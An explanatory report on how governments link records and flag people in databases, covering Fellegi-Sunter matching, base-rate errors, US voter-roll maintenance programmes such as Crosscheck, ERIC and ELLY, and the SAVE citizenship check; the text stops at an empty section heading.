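# Data-driven decisions by governments: what AI and data science can and cannot safely decide

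## How governments check people against data

Governments keep records on almost everyone they serve, and they have long compared those records to find people who should not be on a list or receiving a payment. Election offices compare voter rolls with records of deaths, driving licences and citizenship. Welfare agencies compare claims with tax records, and some child-protection services use software to score the families that callers report to them. These practices all raise the question of whether a public body can safely act on what its databases hold about a person, since an error can take away someone's vote or lead to a demand for money they do not owe.

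Governments use three kinds of software to check people against data. Rule-based matching compares records and marks anyone who meets a condition written in advance, such as a name on the voter roll that also appears in a file of deaths. A trained risk score is a number from a statistical model fitted to past cases, and it measures how closely a new case resembles the past ones that ended badly. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes in text and returns text, so an official can give it a grant description and get back a written judgement. A *flag* is an output from any of these that marks a person for doubt, review or action.

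Many systems that people call AI in this debate are matching rules. The Straits Times (2026) reported that an "AI-based algorithm" had flagged voters in the Indian state of West Bengal, and Oxford Law Blogs wrote of an "AI tool". But the newspaper described simple conditions for flagging a voter, such as a name spelled differently in the 2002 and 2025 rolls, or more than six voters linked to one ancestor. The software may use a trained model somewhere, say to compare spellings, but none of these conditions requires one. Deepak P, Simoes and MacCarthaigh (2023), in *AI and Core Electoral Processes*, looked for machine learning in *list maintenance*, the routine work of adding, correcting and removing entries on a voter roll. They found little evidence of it at the time, though they did find name matching and checks against licence and postal data. Calling such systems AI leads people to look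 for a fault in a model when the fault may lie in a rule that a clerk could apply by hand.

### Linking records step by step

Before a government can compare what two databases hold about someone, it has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is called *record linkage*, and it usually works by comparing names, birth dates and identity numbers. The task would be almost trivial if both databases held one reliable number for each person, but governments often lack such a number or have it for only part of the population.

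Linking records begins with cleaning them. Britain's Ministry of Justice built a program called Splink to link people's records across courts, prisons and probation. The ministry's *Splink Master Record* lists the cleaning steps: putting text in capitals, standardising punctuation, writing every birth date in the same format and removing invalid postcodes.

The next step is to compare the records, but large lists produce too many pairs to check them all. Two lists of 5 million people each make 25 trillion possible pairs, according to the National Research Council's *Improving State Voter Registration Databases* (2010), a study from the US National Academies. Programs therefore sort records into blocks, say by sex and year of birth, and compare only records in the same block. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of the field, explain that records in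 different blocks automatically count as non-matches, so a mistyped birth year can keep a program from matching two records of the same person.

Inside a block, the program compares records field by field. It may require an exact match, tolerate small spelling differences, or treat Bill and William as equal. The simplest systems then apply a fixed rule, such as agreement on every field, and Binette and Steorts report that fixed rules are the most common method in practice. These rules are easy to explain, but a small difference between two records can make them miss a match. The National Research Council gives the example of a registration card for Tom T Bowden and a Social Security record for Taylor T Bowden, with the same birth date and Social Security number. The Social Security Administration's check for new voters required exact agreement on first and last name, so it would return "no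 match found" for this pair. As far as the Council's committee could learn, nobody had tested those criteria before the check went into use.

Statistical offices tend to weigh the evidence instead. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the usual method in 1969, and *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps* (2025) describes it as the "gold" standard in national statistics. It needs two probabilities for each field, which Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a page of the program's manual, interprets as data quality and coincidence. The letter *m* stands for the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to one person, and *u* for the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement then adds this weight to the pair's score:

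$$\log_2\left(\frac{m}{u}\right)$$

If 98% of true pairs agree on birth date (*m* = 0.98) and one unrelated pair in 10,000 does (*u* = 0.0001), agreement adds about 13.3 points and disagreement subtracts about 5.6. Agreement on sex can add at most 1 point, because half of unrelated pairs also agree on it. A perfect identity number would have *m* = 1 and *u* = 0, so agreement on it alone would establish a match.

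The program adds the weights to a starting value that reflects how rare true matches are among all pairs. In Splink's worked example, the starting value is −6.67, or roughly one true match per hundred pairs. Forename and surname add 4.74 and 6.49, birth date and city subtract 1.97 and 1.12, and the email address adds 8.00. The total is 9.48 after rounding, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the records belong to one person. Without the email address, the probability would be about 74%.

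The starting value matters as much as any field. If the same pair turned up in a comparison of two lists of 5 million people, with everyone once on each list and no blocking, only one pair in 5 million would be a true match. The starting value would drop to about −22, and the same evidence would give a probability of about 1.4%. Agreement that is convincing in a small file can easily be coincidence in a national one. Adding weights is also valid only if the fields are independent. Twins are the obvious exception, because they share a birth date and usually a surname and an address.

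The last element is the *threshold*, the score above which the program treats two records as one person. Fellegi and Sunter used two cut-offs. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a clerk reviews the pairs in between. The office first chooses the rates of false links and missed links it will tolerate, then uses the method to find the cut-offs that leave the clerk the fewest pairs to review.

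Live systems often match records without a clerk. The Ministry of Justice describes its matching as usually automatic, with a single threshold, though in some uses a member of staff chooses from a list of candidates. The ministry also acknowledges that it has no ground truth for measuring accuracy, because people who label pairs by hand cannot be sure of the answer either, and their labels differ. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and the National Research Council calls the tolerable rate of false matches a policy choice.

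### Why errors remain

*Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) notes that even a suitable threshold does not guarantee a linkage free of errors. Part of the reason is that different people can share the same identifying details. The National Research Council calculated that about 25,000 plausible birth dates and 10,000 possible four-digit endings of a Social Security number make 250 million combinations, for a population of 300 million. If Americans were spread randomly over those combinations, about 70% would share theirs with someone else.

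Adding first and last name greatly reduces the number of people who match. The Council thought all four items together were very likely to identify one person, and it estimated a false match rate well below 0.004% for less common names. But many files lack the four digits, and two strangers with the same common name can share a birth date by chance. Each extra field also adds another chance of error. If first name, last name and birth year each contain typing errors 3% of the time, an exact match on all three misses about 9% of the true pairs.

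Matching errors also affect some groups more than others. Among the causes, the National Research Council lists Spanish double surnames, Asian names that put the family name first, and names from other alphabets that clerks transcribe in several ways. A naturalised citizen used to European dates may write 1 March as 01/03, which an American clerk reads as 3 January. Records also go out of date. If 16% of them change in some field each year, 40% of a database that nobody updates is out of date after three years.

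Germany plans to base its 2031 census entirely on administrative registers. Statisticians would search ten other files, from driving licences to agricultural insurance, for a "sign of life" from each registered resident, meaning a recent contact with some authority. A common personal number should connect the files, but probably not all of them will contain it in time. Schnell and Weiand (November 2026) simulated the problem at national scale in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*. They generated a synthetic population of 80.2 million people, derived registers from it, added errors, and linked the registers with Splink under 1,458 combinations of conditions.

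Without the common number and without duplicate entries, more than 99.9% of the links that the program made were correct on average, regardless of data quality. But for registers that cover at least half the population, Schnell and Weiand expect between 500,000 and 1,000,000 missed links per register, even with good data and every available identifier. With the worst data and only names, birth date and sex as identifiers, the number of missed links reached 4.9 million.

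Some pairs were missed because the researchers followed German official practice and tuned the linkage to avoid false links. A looser threshold would recover some of these pairs but also create false ones. Their main explanation, though, is that names and birth dates repeat too often in a population of that size to identify everyone uniquely, and a better algorithm would have trouble recovering information that the registers do not contain. Clerks could resolve doubtful cases by hand, but 450,000 cases for one register, at fifteen minutes each, would occupy about 66 people for a year.

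The common number does not solve the problem either, because someone must first add it to each old record, which itself requires record linkage. In a pilot with Germany's weapons register, this worked for only about 90% of the people. The simulation uses error rates from a single study of young people in Hamburg, which Schnell and Weiand multiplied by 4, 8 or 16 to imitate years of neglect. They suspect their synthetic names are cleaner than the real ones, in which case the true number of missed links would be higher.

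### Wrong flags when the target is rare

Statisticians can tolerate some missed links in a census if they know roughly how many there are. Errors are harder to tolerate in decisions about individuals, and the kind of linkage error that does harm depends on how the data is used. A false link puts an innocent person under suspicion when an office searches for its voters in a file of convicted felons, while a missed link does the harm when the office searches for new applicants in a government file to confirm their details, as with Tom Bowden.

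Counting people is clearer than counting pairs of records. A *false positive* is a person the tool flags although nothing is wrong, and a *false negative* is a person the tool should have flagged but did not. The *base rate* is the share of the whole population that has the property the tool is meant to detect. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly.

In a hypothetical roll of 1,000,000 voters, 200 are ineligible, a base rate of 0.02%. A tool catches 95% of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags 0.1% of the eligible ones. It produces 190 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so its precision is 190 out of 1,190, or 16%. About five of every six flagged people are eligible voters, even though the tool classifies 99.9% of the roll correctly.

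If the tool's makers cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.01%, it would still flag about 100 lawful voters, and precision would rise to about 66%. Precision would rise just as much if the tool stayed the same but ineligible voters were ten times as common. An official therefore learns little from a vendor's accuracy figure without an estimate of the base rate, which is often what people disagree about.

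A tool with a precision of 16% can still be useful as a *screen*, a first pass that selects cases for checking but does not decide them. It reduced a million names to 1,190, which one clerk could check in about eight weeks at fifteen minutes a name. If an office cancelled all 1,190 registrations without checking them, it would strike off about five lawful voters for every unlawful one.

False negatives can be harder to see, and software that checks a voter list also misses eligible people who never got onto it. Deepak P and colleagues point out that such software can search for names to remove, but has no entry to examine for a person who is missing from the list. They therefore expect automated list maintenance to lean towards removal.

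### Data, flag, decision, remedy

There are four steps between a database and its effect on someone's life, and any of them can fail while the others work. The data may be wrong, out of date, or a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the law is about, such as an old citizenship entry used in place of present citizenship. Linking a person to the correct entry still gives the wrong answer if that entry is out of date. The flag fails when the rule, score or threshold marks the wrong people, and this is the kind of failure that error rates measure.

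When a check flags someone, officials decide what to do next. The National Research Council found that American states treated new applicants without a match differently. Some registered them anyway, some asked for identification at the polling place, and a Florida law then under challenge in court kept them off the roll. Each error therefore did more harm in Florida, although the check's error rate was the same there. In most cases, the National Research Council adds, law or policy requires registrars to contact the voter about a discrepancy before they change the record. This safeguard is weaker if staff show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

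The remedy covers what a wrongly flagged person can do, how quickly, and who has the *burden of proof*, meaning who must show that the person is or is not entitled to something. The Ministry of Justice has no complaints procedure specific to Splink because the program does not directly make decisions about individuals. People can use the justice system's general procedures, and staff can record a correction so that the error does not recur. But courts use Splink to find probation records when they prepare a case for sentence, and a defendant whose papers included a stranger's record would have to discover the mix-up before they could complain or have it corrected.

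Many critics blame administration. The Leaflet's *Fixing India's electoral rolls*, an opinion piece, calls the duplicate and missing entries on India's voter lists a "governance failure" and traces them to weak local capacity. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Ben Green, a public-policy scholar at the University of Michigan, who judges an algorithm less by its accuracy scores than by its effects in use. The cases can test the claim that these failures come from governance rather than statistics. If it is true, the same tools with the same error rates would do little harm in an office that chose suitable data, checked each flag before acting on it and corrected mistakes quickly.

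## Finding American voters who moved or registered twice

The United States has no national voter roll. States and counties keep their own lists, and no common identity number links a voter's records across them. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, report that about 10% of Americans move each year and that many never tell the election office. They cite an estimate that up to one in eight registrations is no longer valid.

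Election officials can track deaths more easily than moves, because state and federal agencies record deaths and share the data. *The Inaccuracy of the Supplemental Process in Identifying Movers* (Swift and Loving, 2026) points out that officials have no comparable source for moves. They piece together evidence from driving-licence records, address changes filed with the Postal Service and undelivered official mail.

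Many outdated registrations stay on the voter rolls. *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 3% of American voters are registered in two states, usually because they have moved. Voting twice in one election is a crime, and people disagree about how often voters with duplicate registrations do it. *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025) describes some advocacy groups that equate removing registrations with disenfranchisement, and others that call the rolls "dirty".

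### What the law requires before a removal

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 governs how most states remove voters from their rolls. Any programme that removes voters must be uniform and nondiscriminatory, so a county cannot pick out one group of voters for checking. Election offices also may not remove people merely because they have not voted. Six states, including Wisconsin, are exempt because when Congress passed the Act they either had no registration requirement or let people register on election day.

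The Act sets a fixed procedure for suspected movers. An office with evidence of a move sends the voter a forwardable notice with a return card. If the voter confirms a move out of the area, the office deletes the registration. If the move was local, it updates the address. A voter who does not answer becomes "inactive" but can still vote. The office may delete the registration only if the voter then neither votes nor contacts the office through two federal general elections. Systematic removals must also stop 90 days before a federal election, which gives people removed by mistake some time to notice.

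Under these rules, a match between two databases allows an election office to open an inquiry but is not enough to cancel a registration. The weak point is that when a voter doesn't reply to the notice, the office cannot tell whether they mistook it for junk mail or left the state.

### Crosscheck and the arithmetic of shared names

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, led by Kansas, was the first large attempt to find people registered in two states. According to the MIT Election Lab, it began in 2005 with four states and grew to nearly 30. The early version matched two registrations only if the first, middle and last names and the birth date were identical. By 2012 the program was sending each state a list of its registrations that shared only a first name, last name and birth date with a registration in another state. It handled more than 45 million records that year and flagged more than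 a million.

Strangers with the same common name sometimes share a birth date, and a short calculation gives the expected number. Suppose two states each have 400 registered voters with the same first and last name, and nobody is on both lists. Each of the 400 voters in one state can be paired with each of the 400 in the other, which makes 160,000 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, there are about 21,915 possible dates, and the expected number of pairs that share one is:

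$$\frac{400 \times 400}{60 \times 365.25} \approx 7.3$$

About seven pairs of strangers would therefore appear on the list of suspected duplicates, even though every record is accurate and nobody has registered twice. The number of false pairs is proportional to the product of the two groups' sizes, so 800 namesakes in each state would produce about 29. An even spread of birth dates also gives the fewest false pairs. Names go in and out of fashion, and if all the namesakes were born within the same 20 years, the 400 in each state would produce about 22.

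Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) used this arithmetic in *One Person, One Vote* to estimate double voting. They started with a commercial file of 126 million vote records from the 2012 presidential election. An improbable 14% of these records listed a birthday on the first of a month, which officials sometimes enter when they do not know the real date. The researchers dropped those records, along with seven states whose data looked unreliable, and kept 104 million. Among these, 763,133 pairs of votes shared a first name, last name and birth date.

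They then subtracted the pairs they would expect by chance. For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, let *n* be the number of vote records, *m* the number of pairs with the same birthday, and *p<sub>b</sub>* the probability of being born on day *b*. The estimated number of double votes in the group is:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{m - \binom{n}{2}\sum_b p_b^2}{1 - \sum_b p_b^2}$$

The chance that two people in the group share a birthday is the sum of the squares of each day's share of births, which is about 1 in 365 if births fall evenly over the year. If 100 people with one name and birth year voted, they form 4,950 pairs, and about 13.6 of them would share a birthday by chance. A file with 15 pairs sharing a birthday would therefore suggest about 1.4 double votes.

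Birthdays are unevenly spread, though. More babies are born on weekdays than at weekends, women called June are often born in June, and many Josefinas were born on 19 March, their name day. Accounting for these patterns lowered the researchers' estimate of double votes by about a quarter compared with assuming that birthdays were evenly spread. An earlier method also ignored how the popularity of names changes from year to year, and on the same data it would have given about 200,000 double votes, roughly ten times as many.

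The result was 21,724 double votes, so about 97% of the matching pairs were two different people. The researchers scaled this up to account for the dropped records, which gave about 33,000 double votes nationwide, or one for every 4,000 voters.

Even that estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the record of who voted is perfect. Goel and colleagues describe the case of Charles Jeter, a North Carolina politician who appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. If 1.3% of registrations had such errors, they would account for nearly all the apparent double votes. The researchers compared Philadelphia's paper poll books from 2010 with its electronic records and found that 1% of the registrations with no vote in the book had one in the electronic file. If the whole country had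 that error rate, the estimate would fall to about one double vote in 13,000. But Philadelphia is only one city, and the researchers present its figure as an illustration.

### What cancelling the duplicates would do

Iowa gave Goel and colleagues the 100,140 pairs of registrations that Crosscheck had sent it before the 2012 election, and told them whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers matched. Both numbers were known for 34,900 pairs. The researchers checked which of these registrations people had used to vote.

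| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Pairs with the same four digits | Pairs with different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Crosscheck was fairly good at finding duplicate registrations, since about 74% of these pairs belonged to one person. It was almost useless for finding double voters, because only seven of the 1,483 pairs in which both registrations had a vote had matching digits. The flag's precision was therefore 74% or 0.5%, depending on whether an official took it to mean a duplicate registration or a double vote. Crosscheck encouraged the confusion in 2013, when it announced 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

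Indiana told its local registrars to cancel a registration if another state had one with the same name and birth date and a later registration date. In the Iowa data, such a rule would have prevented seven double votes and cancelled 2,542 registrations that people used to cast their only vote. That is about 360 legitimate votes impeded for each double vote prevented, though Goel and colleagues give the ratio as roughly 300. This ratio covers only pairs known to be one person. If an office applied the rule to every pair in the table, it would also cancel the registrations of about 3,150 voters who shared a name and birth date with a stranger, and the ratio would rise to around 800.

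The rule fails even for true duplicates because the earlier date does not always mark the abandoned registration. Some states record when a person first registered, and others record when the entry last changed. Someone who leaves a state and later returns may get their old entry back with its old date. The Iowa pairs are not a random sample of the country, but the researchers calculate that even if double voting were five to ten times as common, the rule would stop many more legitimate votes than double votes. A federal appeals court blocked Indiana's policy in 2019.

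Supporters of interstate checks reply that officials rarely catch double voters. The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* argues that some states ignore the reports they receive, so people can vote in two states with little risk. It lists convictions, including that of a New Hampshire man who also voted in Massachusetts in 2016. Such cases are real, and the number of prosecutions is weak evidence of how many other double voters escape. But the estimate by Goel and colleagues does not depend on prosecutions, and it would miss only people who registered under false details or whose records contain errors that hide the match.

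Duplicate registrations can also matter when nobody votes twice. Dahl and colleagues estimate that in 2020 about 317,000 people with two registrations chose to vote in the state where their vote would count for more or was easier to cast. Supporters of both parties did so, which kept the net effect small. This gives states a reason to clean up duplicates, but not to cancel them based on a date alone.

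Other states' experience suggests that how officials handle a match matters as much as the data behind it. In 2006 Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee compared their rolls using full Social Security numbers, a much better identifier than Crosscheck had. A matching number can show that two entries belong to one person, but not where that person lives now. Kentucky removed 8,105 voters who seemed to have registered more recently in one of the other two states. A month later, 259 of them came to vote in the primary, and a court ordered the state to restore everyone.

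Oregon and Washington took more care in 2008. They wrote to 1,312 voters near their shared border whose names and birth dates matched across the two states' rolls, and asked which registration to cancel. The states cancelled 731 registrations at the voters' request and did not remove anyone who failed to reply. This approach leaves some outdated registrations on the rolls.

Crosscheck ended over security rather than accuracy. Public records requests in 2017 revealed that its files were on an insecure server with weak passwords, and personal details of 945 voters became public. The program stopped in 2019 after a lawsuit. Kentucky is still working on how to match voters across states, and News From The States' *After lawsuit, Kentucky updates rule to match voter registration with out-of-state records* (2026) reports that officials there wrote a new regulation after a civic group sued.

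### ERIC and the suspected movers of Wisconsin

In 2012, seven states founded the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit that its member states fund and direct. At least every 60 days, members send ERIC their voter rolls and motor-vehicle records. Its staff compare these with each other, with Social Security death records and with postal changes of address, then send each state lists of voters who seem to have moved, died or registered twice. ERIC also lists residents who seem eligible but have not registered, and members agree to contact most of the people on both kinds of list. By April 2025, ERIC had identified 13.5 million moves between member states.

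Outsiders could not tell how often those flags were wrong. ERIC's membership agreement forbids states to disclose its data, partly because federal law protects motor-vehicle records. Huber and colleagues were able to study the flags in Wisconsin because election officials there had listed most of the flagged voters in public documents.

In October 2017 ERIC told Wisconsin that 341,855 registered voters might have moved. The state's election commission sent each of them a postcard, and 6,153 people wrote back to confirm their address. The commission removed the other 335,702 from the roll at once, which Wisconsin could do because it is exempt from the 1993 Act. Some of them then turned up to vote in the February 2018 primary. The commission restored 12,133 registrations where the data looked doubtful, and for the remaining elections of 2018 it printed the other names in separate "movers poll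 books". Anyone in these books who still lived at the old address could sign and vote.

Poll books are public in Wisconsin. The researchers collected them from a random sample of places, used software to read the registration numbers of 60,145 people, and looked these up in the state's voter files from before and after the elections. In the sample, 1,695 people had voted at their old address, which meant that ERIC had wrongly flagged them. After weighting the sample to the whole state and adjusting for people who had re-registered, the researchers put the share at about 4% of everyone in the movers books.

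That figure is a minimum, because it misses people who stayed put and did not vote. Among the suspected movers who did vote somewhere in Wisconsin, about 9% voted at their old address. The researchers think this probably overestimates the share for the whole list, since a vote at an old address is easier to trace than one at a new address.

The movers books don't include the errors that the state had already corrected. Adding the 6,153 people who returned the postcard and the 12,133 whom the commission restored to the roughly 9,700 who voted from their old address gives about 28,000, or 8% of everyone ERIC flagged. Only about a fifth of these 28,000 people had returned the postcard, which was the only safeguard in place when the commission removed the names.

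Many of the wrong flags involved voters whom ERIC had correctly linked to their own records. The commission found that some had registered a car at a business address or a holiday home, and that others were students who got a driving licence while living away at college. The address in a motor-vehicle record is not always where someone lives. In other cases the two files spelled the same street differently.

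The movers books were wrong more often about minority voters than about white voters. Wisconsin does not record voters' race, so Huber and colleagues estimated it from surnames and the makeup of each neighbourhood. About 2.7% of white people in the books voted at their old address, compared with about 6.5% of people from minorities and about 8% of Black people. The gap was about a third smaller among people in the same municipality. The researchers had expected flats and crowded households to explain it, since unit numbers and shared surnames complicate matching, but people in such homes were slightly less likely to be flagged by mistake. Their best remaining explanation is that members of minorities move more often, which makes it harder to tell which of several addresses is current, but they lacked the moving histories to test this. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin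 to purge thousands of eligible voters* found a similar pattern by postal area in a later list of suspected movers.

Wisconsin used the same flags in two ways within a few months. In February, a wrongly flagged voter had to register again at the polling place, while in April the voter only had to sign a different book. The error rate had hardly changed, but each error did much less harm to the voter. The racial gap in the flags would remain under either policy, and an office that only softens the consequences would not discover it. Huber and colleagues do not want states to abandon ERIC, since most of its flags were right. They recommend treating a flag as evidence that a voter might have moved, trying more than one way to reach the person, and distinguishing the 83,743 postcards that came back undelivered from the 251,959 that went unanswered.

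### Treating non-voters as movers

States that follow the 1993 Act can choose what counts as the first sign of a move. In *Husted v. Randolph Institute* (2018), the Supreme Court let Ohio send notices to people because they had not voted for two years. The Court reasoned that the state removed people for not answering the notice as well as for not voting. In a 2024 federal survey, 24 states listed failure to vote among their sources for finding movers. Election offices already have records of who voted, so the information costs almost nothing, but people skip elections for many reasons besides moving.

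Swift and Loving, who work for the voter-file monitoring project VoteShield, measured how well this works. Their study, a conference draft from January 2026, follows more than 35.5 million registrations that 18 states marked inactive between 2017 and 2024. They counted the inactive flag as a confirmed mistake if the voter later became active again at the same address, and counted the voter as a probable mover if the state eventually deleted the registration.

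Iowa made these notices mandatory for non-voters in 2021. Before the change, about 5% of people marked inactive who had skipped the previous election later became active again at the same address. In the latest election cycle, nearly 45% did. The rate for people who had voted never went above 20%, and it peaked before the new law. The rate also rose in Ohio, which has a similar rule, but not in the states the researchers examined that had no mandatory rule.

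Across all 18 states, counties with mandatory notices identified movers less accurately if their state was outside ERIC. Counties in states with both the notices and ERIC membership did about as well as counties with neither. Swift and Loving take this as some evidence that ERIC's better data offset the harm from a poor indicator. But Iowa and Ohio both left ERIC after 2022, so their latest figures may reflect the loss of ERIC's data as well as the notices. The measure also understates mistakes, because it counts voters who ignore the mail and don't vote in two general elections as movers, even if they haven't moved.

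### The dispute over ERIC

Nine states have left ERIC since 2022, and one of them, Virginia, has rejoined, according to *The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC* (Manion and Kimball, 2026). The paper draws on interviews with 17 election officials in six states, a small and preliminary sample. No local official interviewed had been consulted before their state withdrew, and most then had to scramble for data on people who had moved away. The officials disagreed about whether their rolls had become less accurate, but agreed that keeping them accurate took more work. Everyone who gave an opinion wanted to rejoin.

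Eleven states, including six that left ERIC, now share data through the Alabama Voter Integrity Database. It compares voter rolls to find duplicates but has no technical staff to help states with the matching. Manion and Kimball think it resembles Crosscheck. The organisers have released little about how the matching works, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it repeats Crosscheck's errors.

Critics of ERIC mostly object on privacy and political grounds. On 2 September 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote to the Justice Department that ERIC exposed the private data of millions of citizens to unknown contractors. He also accused ERIC of obstructing the government's efforts against voting by noncitizens, which include a federal citizenship check of voter rolls. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said that groups like ERIC use voter data to help the left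 turn out its supporters. In October the director of Georgia's State Election Board asked the Justice Department to investigate ERIC's sharing of voter and motor-vehicle data with another nonprofit.

Rice (2026), writing in an outlet that opposes these critics, reports in *Georgia's GOP-controlled election board wants DOJ to investigate nonpartisan voter roll maintenance* that ERIC "firmly rejects" the charge of partisan use, and that a federal court this year found similar allegations frivolous and punished the lawyers who made them. ERIC does ask states to invite eligible people to register, which is a reason for political suspicion, but the states send the invitations, and they go to residents of any party. ERIC's secrecy about error rates is a separate problem, and leaving ERIC solves it only if the replacement is more open.

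### ELLY and private challenges in Georgia

Private citizens also search the rolls. A 2021 Georgia law lets a voter challenge an unlimited number of registrations, and activists have filed thousands of challenges. *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (Groves, Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) cites a count of more than 185,000 challenges nationwide in 2024, nearly half of them in Georgia. Very few of those challenges led to a removal.

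Many of the challengers used EagleAI, a program by Rick Richards, a retired doctor from Augusta. County boards often rejected the results. Cobb County dismissed 99.84% of them in 2024, according to *Watchdog Sues DOJ for Records*, a press release from American Oversight, which campaigns against the tool. In 2026 Richards began promoting a successor called ELLY, which draws on more than 20 sources, including property tax records, address changes and obituaries. Staff of the State Election Board began using it, and one of the board's investigators sent Chatham County about 220 registrations that ELLY had identified, with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL".

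ELLY lacks driving-licence numbers, Social Security numbers and full birth dates, so it has even less to match on than Crosscheck had. In the earlier example of 400 namesakes in each of two states, matching on birth year instead of full birth date would raise the number of chance matches from seven to about 2,700. An address can rule out many of these, but less reliably when the tool is looking for people who have moved.

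Anne Dover, the elections director of Cherokee County, compared ELLY with official records. She found it had marked her spouse as a possible double voter and the wife of a county election board member as possibly dead. It had also listed 50 voters as living at nonresidential addresses, which she said was wrong. She told the state board that the tool's voting histories were "consistently incorrect". Her comparison shows that ELLY makes serious mistakes, but she did not check a random sample of its flags, so her results can't be used to estimate what share of them are correct.

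Richards accepts that the tool produces false positives. He told Groves that ELLY only "surfaces discrepancies" and does not allege fraud. He said election officials decide what to do with the results. He also says that county boards rejected earlier challenges without seriously considering them. Georgia's officials find real errors on the rolls, such as wrong birth years and voters registered at a post office box, which the state does not allow.

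He defends ELLY as a screen, but the person who runs it doesn't have to check the names it flags. A challenger can produce names in bulk with little effort, while the county has to investigate each one. Unless someone has measured what share of the flags are correct, the county can't tell whether the work is worthwhile. The challenger also formally accuses the voter before anyone has compared the flag with official records.

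After the November 2026 midterms, a member of the Forsyth County election board used information from the tool to challenge dozens of ballots, four of them supposedly from dead voters. Clark, Blau and Harris found that all four were alive (*A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead*, 2026). The board rejected the challenge.

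## The US citizenship check of voter rolls

Georgia's private challengers search for ineligible voters in data without Social Security numbers or full birth dates. The federal government has both, and since May 2025 it has let election offices use them to check whether people on their rolls are citizens. The offices do this through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), an online service of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security. With a Social Security number, SAVE can usually find the right person, so it is less likely than Crosscheck to confuse people who share a name. Its best-documented errors come from old entries in the right person's record.

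A noncitizen who registers or votes in a federal election commits a crime. Applicants have to declare that they are citizens when they register, but until recently election offices had few ways to check.

### From single queries to whole voter rolls

SAVE dates from 1987. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explain that agencies that pay benefits, such as unemployment insurance, first used it to check applicants' immigration status. States have been able to check voters with it since 2005, but few used to do so. Each query covered one person, carried a fee and required an identifier from Homeland Security, such as the alien registration number that immigrants receive. Election offices rarely know these numbers, and most people born in the United States do not have one.

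In practice, an office could check only people it already knew were immigrants. Five states sued the federal government because SAVE could not answer most of their requests, according to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). The application asked the Supreme Court to keep the newer version of SAVE running.

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship checks and the Social Security Administration to open its records for those checks. The new version of SAVE appeared two months later. An office can now upload a spreadsheet of thousands of voters, identifying each by a full Social Security number or its last four digits. SAVE looks them up in Social Security records, which also cover people born in the United States.

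USCIS and the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, called the new version "a single, reliable source" for checking citizenship nationwide, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025). By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed agreements to use it for voter registration or list maintenance.

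### One query for a naturalised citizen

In June 2026, Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled against the new SAVE and described in her opinion how a query works. A query can go wrong for, for example, a voter who received her Social Security number in 2008 as a lawful permanent resident, became a citizen in 2016 and then registered to vote.

An election official enters a voter's first name, last name, birth date, the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number and the reason for the check. SAVE sends these to the Social Security Administration, which searches its master file. The reply shows whether the number, name and birth date match, whether the voter has died, and the citizenship code on the voter's record. Code A stands for a US citizen and code B for a legal alien who may work. Four more codes cover other groups, such as students with restricted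 permission to work, and the field can be blank.

Her record has code B because that was correct in 2008. If SAVE has an immigration number for her, either from the election office or from her Social Security record, it searches 16 more federal systems. If those do not confirm her citizenship, an analyst reviews the case by hand and can consult paper files. Homeland Security should have a record of her naturalisation, so these checks will probably confirm that she is a citizen.

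The automated query stops if there is no immigration number. The election office receives the message "Immigration Enumerator Required – Resubmit with Additional Information", but it is unlikely to have the number. Its agreement with Homeland Security then requires it to contact the voter and ask for proof of citizenship.

In this example, her name, birth date and number correctly linked her to her own record, and a stricter matching rule would have given the same result. The error came from using an old citizenship code as a proxy for present citizenship. She did nothing wrong, since nobody has to tell the Social Security Administration about a change of citizenship until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. A person who naturalises at 25 might not report it for decades.

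Homeland Security warned in internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in the Social Security records could produce "incomplete or false results".

Code B can lead to a long search, which may reveal that the code is wrong, but code A ends the check at once. SAVE would therefore clear a noncitizen whose record wrongly contained an A. Counts of flagged people cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

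The Department of Justice says SAVE only reports that it cannot confirm someone's citizenship, never definitively that the person is not a citizen. This is true of the message in the example, but Sooknanan notes that, after a manual review, SAVE can also return a status such as "Lawful Permanent Resident", which leaves little doubt. States also do not always preserve the distinction. Texas told one naturalised voter in writing that SAVE records showed she was not a United States citizen.

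### How often the flags are wrong

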